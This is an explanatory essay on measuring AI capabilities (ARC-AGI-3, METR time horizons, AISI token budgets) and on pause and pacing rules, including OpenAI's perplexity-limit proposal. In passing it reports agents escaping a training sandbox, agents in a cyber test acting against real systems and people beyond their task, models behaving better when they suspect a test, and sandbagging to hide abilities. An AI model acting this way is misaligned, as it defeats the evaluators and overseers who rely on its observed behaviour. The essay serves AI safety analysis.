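François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposed in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns. A program that needs millions of practice games to play chess well has shown skill, but less intelligence than someone who needs fifty. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, therefore defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

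The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out how each game works and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how few actions this takes. Earlier models did very badly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% and 0.18%. GPT-6 Astra did far better, but how much better depended on the software around it, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports:

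| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. In the other set-up, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses long conversations. With those features, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels. The scores in the standard column suggest that success on these games can be a matter of degree, although the rise from under 1% to almost 100% might look like the sudden change that Ruthenis expects.

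ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, which most real problems lack. The test also counts only what a player does during the game, not how much Astra had practised similar problems in training, which matters by Chollet's standard.

The third attempt, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), is a scoring scheme. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts tests from human psychology to measure ten abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, memory, vision and speed, each counting for 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

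GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and 4 out of 10 for vision. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it. A short test would miss this kind of learning, and the scheme at least shows that it is a separate ability that needs its own test.

The total score is less informative than the separate scores for each ability. A system with full marks on everything except memory storage would get 90%, and so would one that could do everything except hear. The first would forget each day's work by the next, which would matter far more in most jobs than being unable to hear. Hendrycks and colleagues also deliberately leave out specialised professional skills, so the score is not meant to show whether a model can hack or design a weapon.

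None of these definitions works on its own as a test of danger. A system that fully met any of them would be very capable, and the argument from instrumental convergence would apply to it if it had the wrong goals. But a system could fall well short of all three and still have a dangerous skill.

### Why a pass tells us more than a failure

Ruling out an ability is harder than showing one, as Astra's scores illustrate. On low effort in the standard set-up, Astra scored 17.5%, and a tester who stopped there would have thought it bad at learning new games. At the same effort, it scored 98.0% when it could keep its earlier reasoning.

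Extra software can have a large effect too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho, which lets a model hand part of the work to a program that builds and tests a simulation of each game. Tycho reached 100% on the public games in July 2026. The scores above come from different games, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a low score for a model on its own is weak evidence of what people could do with it.

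A calculation shows the imbalance. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. A model with the ability passes our test 60% of the time, and a model without it passes 1% of the time.

- After a pass, the chance that the model has the ability is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.01), or about 98%.
- After a failure, the chance is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.99), or about 29%.

Five failures in a row would bring the second figure down to about 1%, but only if they were independent. If the model fails each time because the software keeps discarding its notes, the fifth failure adds almost no evidence beyond the first. Changing the set-up helps more than repeating the same test.

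A single question can be misleading for similar reasons. Kelly and colleagues arranged their questions in families of four that test the same skill in slightly different ways. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version at least once. The models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but got the other three wrong in only 11 of 324. A tester who happened to choose only the harder version would have concluded that most models lacked the skill.

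A pass can also mislead if the model memorised the answer, guessed it or cheated. Testers can reduce these risks by using new questions and checking how the model reached its answer. They have no similarly direct way to confirm that a model that failed lacks the ability, because they would have to know that no other prompt, tool or amount of thinking would have worked.

Passing many varied tests is good evidence of breadth. If a model correctly answers 20 questions picked at random from a large collection, we can be 95% confident that it would fail no more than about 14% of the rest. After 300 correct answers, the limit is about 1%. These limits apply only to questions like those in the collection, so 300 correct answers to one-minute questions are very weak evidence that a model can complete a month-long project.

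### Best performance and reliable performance

*Humanity's First Exam* was designed to measure separately whether a model can answer a question correctly and whether it will do so every time. Kelly and colleagues had each model answer every question six times. Suppose a model got a question right five times and wrong once. Its accuracy on a single try is 5/6, or 83%. If we pick four of the six attempts at random, at least one must be right, so its best-case score is 100%. But all four are right in only 5 of the 15 possible selections, so its reliability score is 33%.

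The strictest measure requires a model to answer each of the four versions of a question correctly four times, or 16 times in a row. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, and they got at least one answer right in every set of four versions, but they averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure. A small chance of error on each try adds up over 16 tries, as it does over the steps of a long task.

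These figures probably make the models look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly. Individual volunteers got about 91% of the original questions right, a lower rate than the best models achieved on the full set. Giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 more computation for reasoning raised its score on the strictest measure from 35% to 68%, while its best-case score stayed close to 100%.

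For many dangerous uses, a model's best performance matters most. A criminal can put up with a hacking tool that usually fails, so an average score would understate the danger. Reliability matters more when a single mistake would ruin the plan, for example by alerting the defenders. It also matters when people depend on a model for protection. A model that screens requests for help with weapons might catch 98% of them, but an attacker could keep rephrasing a request until it got through.

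## What can evaluators establish in days or weeks?

Outside testers have often had little time with a new model. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that one tester had six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, while some testers of OpenAI's o3 had only days. METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and only with simple scaffolds. In March 2026, METR had limited time to test an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

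A few days may not be enough for even one standard measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes one that usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR first tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. These runs could in theory finish in a day, but software breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

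Testers have limited time to evaluate a model, and they also limit the time and computation it can spend on each task. They can underestimate what the model can do if either limit is too low.

### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.

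METR then fits a curve to each model's results, which we can write as:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t))

Here t is the length of the task, H is the model's 50% horizon, β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch's index. If H is 10 hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete 50% of 10-hour tasks, about 23% of 40-hour tasks and about 80% of two-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is about two hours.

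In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explains that the horizon is the amount of human labour an agent can replace with a 50% success rate, and that agents usually work much faster than people. The horizon is therefore not the time an agent can work unsupervised, as people often assume. An agent with a 50% success rate across tasks may still succeed or fail consistently on particular ones. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

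### Why METR ran out of hard tasks

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, and to estimate it METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter up to February, already describes the larger collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it.

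METR could estimate only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. If a model solved all five, and they were a random sample of such tasks, we could be 95% confident only that it would solve more than about 55% of similar ones. That result would be consistent with a horizon of 16 hours or a much longer one. Running the same five tasks again would not help much, because evaluators need more distinct tasks of that length.

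Writing longer tasks is slow. If METR wanted 50 new 32-hour tasks, and two people to complete each one separately, it would need 3,200 hours of skilled work before testing any models.

METR has since added some longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, though they still do worse than people at work that calls for judgement. At that rate, the length would triple in the six months it might take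 to build a new set of tasks.

### How solid are the figures?

The choice of statistical method matters more when few tasks are hard enough to challenge a model. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its analysis in March, its time horizon estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models but changed less for older ones.

METR also treats the human times as exact, although some tasks have only a few successful attempts. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts as well raised the horizons by 28–47%. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 16 hours could then mean a true horizon of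 7 hours or 37. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The trend is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one model, but a developer deciding about a particular model needs that model's figure.

A constant doubling time may also hide changes in how fast models are improving. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling in task length adds the same amount of difficulty. For AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Progressing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

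The largest doubt is whether test tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs, because they come with full instructions and a program can check the result. When METR judged agents' work as a whole, performance dropped substantially. This is a good reason not to infer from a one-week time horizon that AI can do any job for a week. The caveat applies less to hacking, because an attacker trying to break into a server can also tell immediately whether an attempt has worked.

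METR has tried to measure usefulness more directly by comparing how fast developers work with and without AI. That method has become unreliable too. Some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up the work, so the raw results probably understate how much AI helps.

### How much computation the model gets

Most tests of agents stop a run after a set number of tokens. UK AISI raised that limit in experiments described in *More compute, more capability*. Models solved about 8% of its narrow hacking tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks took up to 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

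AISI found that an agent needs about five to ten times as many tokens for a task that takes a person ten times as long. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

The token budget can change the conclusion of an evaluation. AISI estimated that the best models had an 80% horizon of about 2 hours on its hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a developer had promised extra precautions once a model's horizon reached 8 hours, the same frontier model would be well short of the threshold at the smaller budget and far past it at the larger one.

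The token budget also affects how fast progress appears to be, because newer models make better use of extra computation. Across models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference that large would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

Extra computation did not help on HealthBench, a set of healthcare tests, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of individual tasks, depending on the collection. AISI thinks extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. Agents can do this in programming and hacking, so tests with small budgets are most likely to underestimate abilities that matter for safety.

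Large budgets also take up evaluators' time. In AISI's hardest network test, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours. Testers with one week could complete three such runs one after another. They could run many at once, but would have few chances to learn from a failure, change the set-up and try again.

### What a clean record leaves open

To find out how a model tends to behave, evaluators can give it opportunities to misbehave and count how often it takes them. Suppose it commits no violations in 300 independent trials. The highest rate p that we can't exclude with 95% confidence is the one that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

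(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives a p of about 1%. The message board that OpenAI's agents set up in July had about 1,200 users. If each agent had a 1% chance of committing a violation, we would expect about 12 violations.

| Trials without a violation | Highest rate not excluded | Expected violations among 1,200 agents at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 114 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 12 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.2 |
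| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.12 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit. But if it were 1 in 1,000, evaluators would have a 74% chance of seeing no violations in 300 trials, while there would be a 70% chance of at least one violation among 1,200 agents. Developers use far more agents than evaluators test, so they may be the first to see rare behaviour.

The calculation also assumes that agents act independently, but the ones that attacked Hugging Face did not. Testing 300 or even 3,000 agents separately would not have revealed how they reacted to one another. Evaluators would have to run many agents together for days to observe that.

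### Models that suspect a test

Models also often notice that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. METR finds that models are typically aware of being tested and behave better when they are aware of it.

If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is not evidence of what it would do otherwise. In the worst case, we would have to discard every trial in which it was suspicious. If that was 96% of 300 trials, 12 would remain, and 12 trials without a violation cannot exclude a violation rate of 22%. This is probably too pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, or believe it and behave no differently. It might also suspect a test during real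 work. But the calculation shows that adding more trials of the same kind would be an inefficient solution.

METR is looking into more realistic simulations, though it does not know whether they are feasible. It is also exploring ways to detect a model's suspicion from its written reasoning or its internal activity.

Realistic tests can cause harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which AISI gave agents internet access because an attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, agents used that access to act against real systems and took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. It limited internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. It could not resume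 most of its testing until around 1 October.

### Which of these limits would more time remove?

Barnett and Thiergart, who both worked at MIRI, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that some of the limits are fundamental as long as evaluators rely on observing behaviour. They still see a use for evaluations, because a model's success on a task establishes a lower bound on what it can do.

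Evaluations can also assess how people might misuse an existing model, but only if the evaluators are better than any likely attacker at getting dangerous work out of it. Developers can give evaluators an advantage, for example by providing a version without safeguards or letting them train the model further for the harmful task. But if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them, attackers can also remove the safeguards and train the model further. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state's intelligence service.

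According to Barnett and Thiergart, evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded in 5% of cases on a test of finding and exploiting one type of software flaw. With better scaffolding from other researchers, the same model succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Nobody has a principled way to tell when the last such improvement has been found.

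They also doubt that evaluations can reliably forecast what the next model will do. Developers hope to see warning signs, called precursor capabilities, some time before dangerous capabilities appear. A model might, for example, learn to find software flaws before it could break into a whole network. But the gap could be shorter than the interval between tests, or a single improvement could produce both abilities at once. A missed warning matters most if the model is misaligned, because it could do damage during training or internal use, before anyone has evaluated the finished version.

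Evaluators have even more trouble assessing an AI that acts on its own aims. To assess misuse, they have to consider only what people could get the model to do, but a misaligned model might use its abilities better than any evaluator could. It might also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, to hide its abilities. Further training can sometimes bring out a hidden ability, but only if people have examples to train on, and nobody has examples of an attack that no human has thought of. Evaluators may also not think to test for a particular danger. For example, a language model that has also learned from genetic data might recognise biological threats that experts miss.

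The lack of an upper bound on a model's capabilities matters less than Barnett and Thiergart suggest, because most decisions don't require proof. If evaluators try several good scaffolds, train the model for the task and spend more on computation than most criminals could afford, repeated failure is fairly good evidence that those criminals will fail too. It is much weaker evidence that a state, or the model acting on its own, would fail.

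Their claim about forecasting also seems too strong for general trends, because the estimated doubling time changes little between methods. The claim is more plausible for particular abilities, since a forecast that horizons will double in four months does not show when a model will learn to break into a well-defended network.

### Curves instead of single scores

AISI addresses underestimation by reporting a capability curve, which shows how a model's results change with more computation. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, readers can see that the score is only a lower bound. AISI is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by finding out when extra computation stops enabling models to complete harder tasks. Because the most informative tests may be expensive, it is developing ways to predict their results from cheaper ones.

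A curve that levels off may still reflect the set-up more than the model. On ARC Prize's games, for example, GPT-6 Astra gained more from keeping its earlier reasoning than from any amount of extra effort in the standard set-up. Evaluators would need curves for several scaffolds, which takes more time. Curves for computation also don't show whether a model behaves well because it suspects a test.

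### Evaluators who stay

Another remedy is to let outsiders work inside the company for longer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic does not want to publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, it wants evaluators to examine the information, understand its systems about as well as it does, and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices using company equipment.

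With this kind of access, evaluators can answer questions that a time horizon doesn't settle, such as whether AI is already speeding up a developer's own research. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the report and a large amount of other unpublished data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

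Outsiders can check little of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations remained very unsure how to interpret it because much of it had several plausible explanations, so longer access doesn't guarantee a clear answer.

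Some critics doubt that an embedded team can restrain a developer. In September, before the arrangement began, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges denies that METR could check Anthropic as a government regulator checks a bank.

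METR disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold, which is some evidence that it will contradict the company in public. The disagreement had little effect on Anthropic, however, because both agreed that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to use.

Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, points out that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. METR publishes its code and data, so other researchers can reanalyse its time horizons, and ErnestScribbler and Fithian found weaknesses in them this way. Outside researchers cannot do the same for a judgement based on evidence that Anthropic has redacted.

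## Which evaluation results should trigger a pause, and what should end it?

When evaluators report an alarming or unclear result, the developer has to decide what to do next, often with a great deal of money at stake. Under a conditional pause, the developer or a law settles part of that decision in advance by specifying which results will stop which work, and what has to happen before the work resumes.

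### Where the idea came from

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) suggests that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it was misaligned. This is the presumption reading of "dangerous by default", with capability as the test. The rule applies however likely or unlikely misuse or misalignment is, and it does not require a pause. A developer could still release such a model, given very strong controls against misuse and very good evidence that the model would behave as intended.

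Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, argued the same year for pausing development only once tests showed a certain level of risk. For example, a developer might have to pause when a model could do 80% of the subtasks involved in copying itself and surviving without human help, with 80% reliability. The pause would last until the developer could show that the associated risks would not arise. Shah preferred this to an immediate ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4. He argued that a later pause would give safety researchers more capable models to study, and that more people would accept a rule that didn't require anyone to give up what they were already doing. He conceded that a simple ban would be harder to game.

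Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* defends responsible scaling policies, in which a developer states which AI abilities it can handle safely with its current protections and when it would be too dangerous to continue. Hubinger argues that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition for ending it in mind, and should write that condition into the policy.

Hubinger thinks capability tests are mostly sufficient while models are too weak to take over. Once models are stronger than that, a developer would need evidence about what the model would try to do, and Hubinger admits that nobody knows how to get it reliably. The policy should therefore say explicitly that a reliable method is still missing, and require a developer to stop if its models reach that point before anyone has found one.

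One commenter wanted firmer promises, such as stopping when a model scores above 20 on a named test of deception and resuming only when it scores below 10 on a stricter test. Another feared that developers would leave a standard undefined until they were close to needing it, then choose whatever standard they could meet.

These proposals bind one developer at a time. In September 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, described a scheme for the whole industry:

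1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, meaning that it shows such a capability, its developer pauses.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause similar work.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds precautions.
5. Developers resume only when they have reached certain safety thresholds.

Developers would pause training and release of the model that failed its evaluation and of similar models, and hold back related research papers. They would also restrict access to similar models already in use, which they can't do if they have published the weights. Public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a law could enforce the scheme. Alaga and Schuett were especially hopeful about the shared auditor, but noted that developers might not want to give one organisation so much power.

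In one survey, 93% of 51 experts agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". This does little to settle which evaluation results should trigger a pause, because people can agree with that statement and still disagree completely about what is sufficiently dangerous.

### How sure does a developer need to be?

Alaga and Schuett do not say where to set the danger threshold. They want it to be very high, because pausing is disruptive, but they also want it to catch every model that could do severe harm. A calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice of threshold depends on.

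Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before testing, and a test wrongly flags 5% of safe models and catches 60% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The test would pass 40 of the dangerous models and 855 of the safe ones, so a model that passed would have about a 4.5% chance of being dangerous (40/895). If the test instead caught 90% of dangerous models, it would pass only ten of them, and the chance would fall to about 1.2% (10/865).

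Whether 4.5% is low enough depends on the stakes. If a pause costs C and would prevent a harm of size H, and p is the chance that the model is dangerous, pausing is better on average when

p × H > C, or p > C/H.

If the harm would be 50 times as bad as pausing, then pausing is the better choice when the probability of harm is above 2%. The developer should therefore pause even if the model passes the weaker test, but may continue development if it passes the stronger one.

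The weaker test is useless for this decision because the risk is above 2% before the test and stays above 2% whatever the result. A test would have to catch about 83% of dangerous models before a pass could change what the developer should do.

The starting estimate matters just as much as the test:

| Chance of danger before testing | After a pass on the 60% test | After a pass on the 90% test |
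|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 15.3% | 4.3% |

Someone who starts at 30% should pause even if the model passes the stronger test, while someone who starts at 1% should pause only if it fails. They can look at the same results and disagree about pausing without either making a mistake.

The rule also assumes that a pause would prevent all of the harm. If it prevented only a quarter, the cut-off would rise to 8%, and a pass on the weaker test would be enough. If the harm were 1,000 times the cost of a pause, the cut-off would fall to 0.1%, and the test would have to detect more than 99% of dangerous models. Evaluators find it so hard to rule abilities out that people who count extinction among the possible harms will rarely find a test good enough.

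### Capabilities and misconduct as triggers

A capability threshold is the most familiar trigger. It can stop work before anyone gets hurt, and it suits misuse well, because a criminal can do harm with a capable model even if the model has no bad aims of its own. Its weakness is that useful models cross it too. A model that can find flaws in hospital software gets the same test result whether it would be used to help the hospital or to attack it.

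A developer could also try to avoid the threshold by training its model to do badly on the test. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests that auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks and having AI systems search the company's research for signs of such training.

A stricter rule would make developers pause when they fail to rule out a capability. Developers could then no longer benefit from weak testing. OpenAI used the same standard for Astra in August 2026, although it responded by tightening security instead of pausing. Because unclear results would count against the developer, pauses would be more common and some would be unnecessary. In the invented example, the developer would pause unless the model passed the stronger test.

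Actual misconduct can also trigger a pause. If agents break into another company's servers, nobody has to estimate whether they could or would. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a training sandbox. But this trigger works only after something has gone wrong, and a model with a hidden aim might give no cause for alarm until it is too late to stop it.

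A misconduct trigger also rewards developers for monitoring their agents less. Suppose 12 of a company's agents commit serious violations, and the company reads a random 5% of all its agents' transcripts. It has about a 46% chance of seeing even one of the violations. If it read half the transcripts, it would almost certainly see one. A misconduct trigger therefore needs to require a minimum level of monitoring. It also needs a definition of serious misconduct, because a company that runs thousands of agents will find some small violation most weeks.

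### Limits on computation

Instead of testing models, a regulator could cap the computation used to train one. A cap has the great advantage that it can stop a training run before it begins. But it is a poor guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less computation. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a statement by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would not have stopped any of these models, some of which advanced the frontier.

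If the computation needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a fixed ceiling on computation would allow models with abilities that once required nine times as much. Regulators could keep lowering the ceiling, but they would need to know how fast efficiency was improving, and developers guard that information closely.

Other proposals limit the total computation that companies use for research. The AI Futures Project suggests that the US government could require companies to use at least 70% of their computation to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. Regulators would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used this share to improve its models would have to publish the results and so help its competitors. Raising the customer share to 100% would create a full pause. Evaluators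 would still measure capabilities, but the government would use the results to adjust the percentages.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) has since proposed a 15% cap on computation for research that improves capabilities, with independent auditors checking what companies disclose. Such a cap needs a definition of what it covers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, because companies will relabel whatever work they can to avoid the cap.

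An alternative to capping the compute used for AI research is to let companies use only older models for that research, for example ones that finished training at least nine months earlier. This lag has a larger effect when progress is fast, which is when the risk is probably greatest. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think caps are about as good or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more effect later.

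An adjustable limit avoids the choice between stopping completely and carrying on as before. For this reason Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is more open to pacing than to pauses, which Leicht views sceptically, but complains that nobody has settled what pacing would involve. Leicht expects policymakers to adopt a flawed mechanism later if nobody works out good ones now.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

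On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limiting how well models can predict data, the ability that pretraining develops most directly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should compare models by how well they predict it.

The measure is perplexity. Give a model some text it has not seen, and let qᵢ be the probability it assigned to the token that actually came at position i. Over N tokens,

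L = −(1/N) × Σ ln qᵢ

L is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and the perplexity is e to the power L. Lower values are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the scores that Pachocki disclosed. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be.

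*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of OpenAI's proposal. Developers would commit to staying within a shared limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of such a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the idea on 30 November. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

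The proposal has two advantages. Nobody needs to guess which dangerous skill will appear next, because the limit applies to general progress. Developers can also measure loss during training, so they could stop a run before it reached the limit.

Comparing models from different companies is harder, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and −ln qᵢ adds up to 90 for each. The one that splits the passage into 100 tokens scores 0.90, while the one that splits it into 130 scores 0.69 and seems far more advanced. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing by the number of characters would remove most of this difference, and OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment would be easy. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) adds that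 training data and methods also affect the score, but suggests starting with comparisons between models from the same family.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised the more serious objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own losses, but described three drawbacks.

The first is that loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), another Chinese report, gives Kaplan's figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Don't Worry About the Vase likewise finds little difference in loss between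 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so a limit set just below GPT-4's level could have missed most of OpenAI's progress over that time.

Second, a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as useful. Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models unintended aims. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) relays a related worry in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train and then jump ahead once the limit rose.

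*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. For example, on a series of yes-or-no questions, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 51% gets every question right, with a loss of 0.67. A model that is 95% confident every time and wrong on one question in ten has a loss of only 0.35. Large differences in loss between generations of models probably still reflect real progress, but a legal limit on loss would make small differences matter.

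Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures cover much of what perplexity misses, but they bring back the problem that a model may not show its full ability when tested. Perplexity seems more useful as an early alarm than as the only limit. If the alarm went off, the developer would have to suspend the training run and test the model thoroughly.

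### A ceiling on estimated risk

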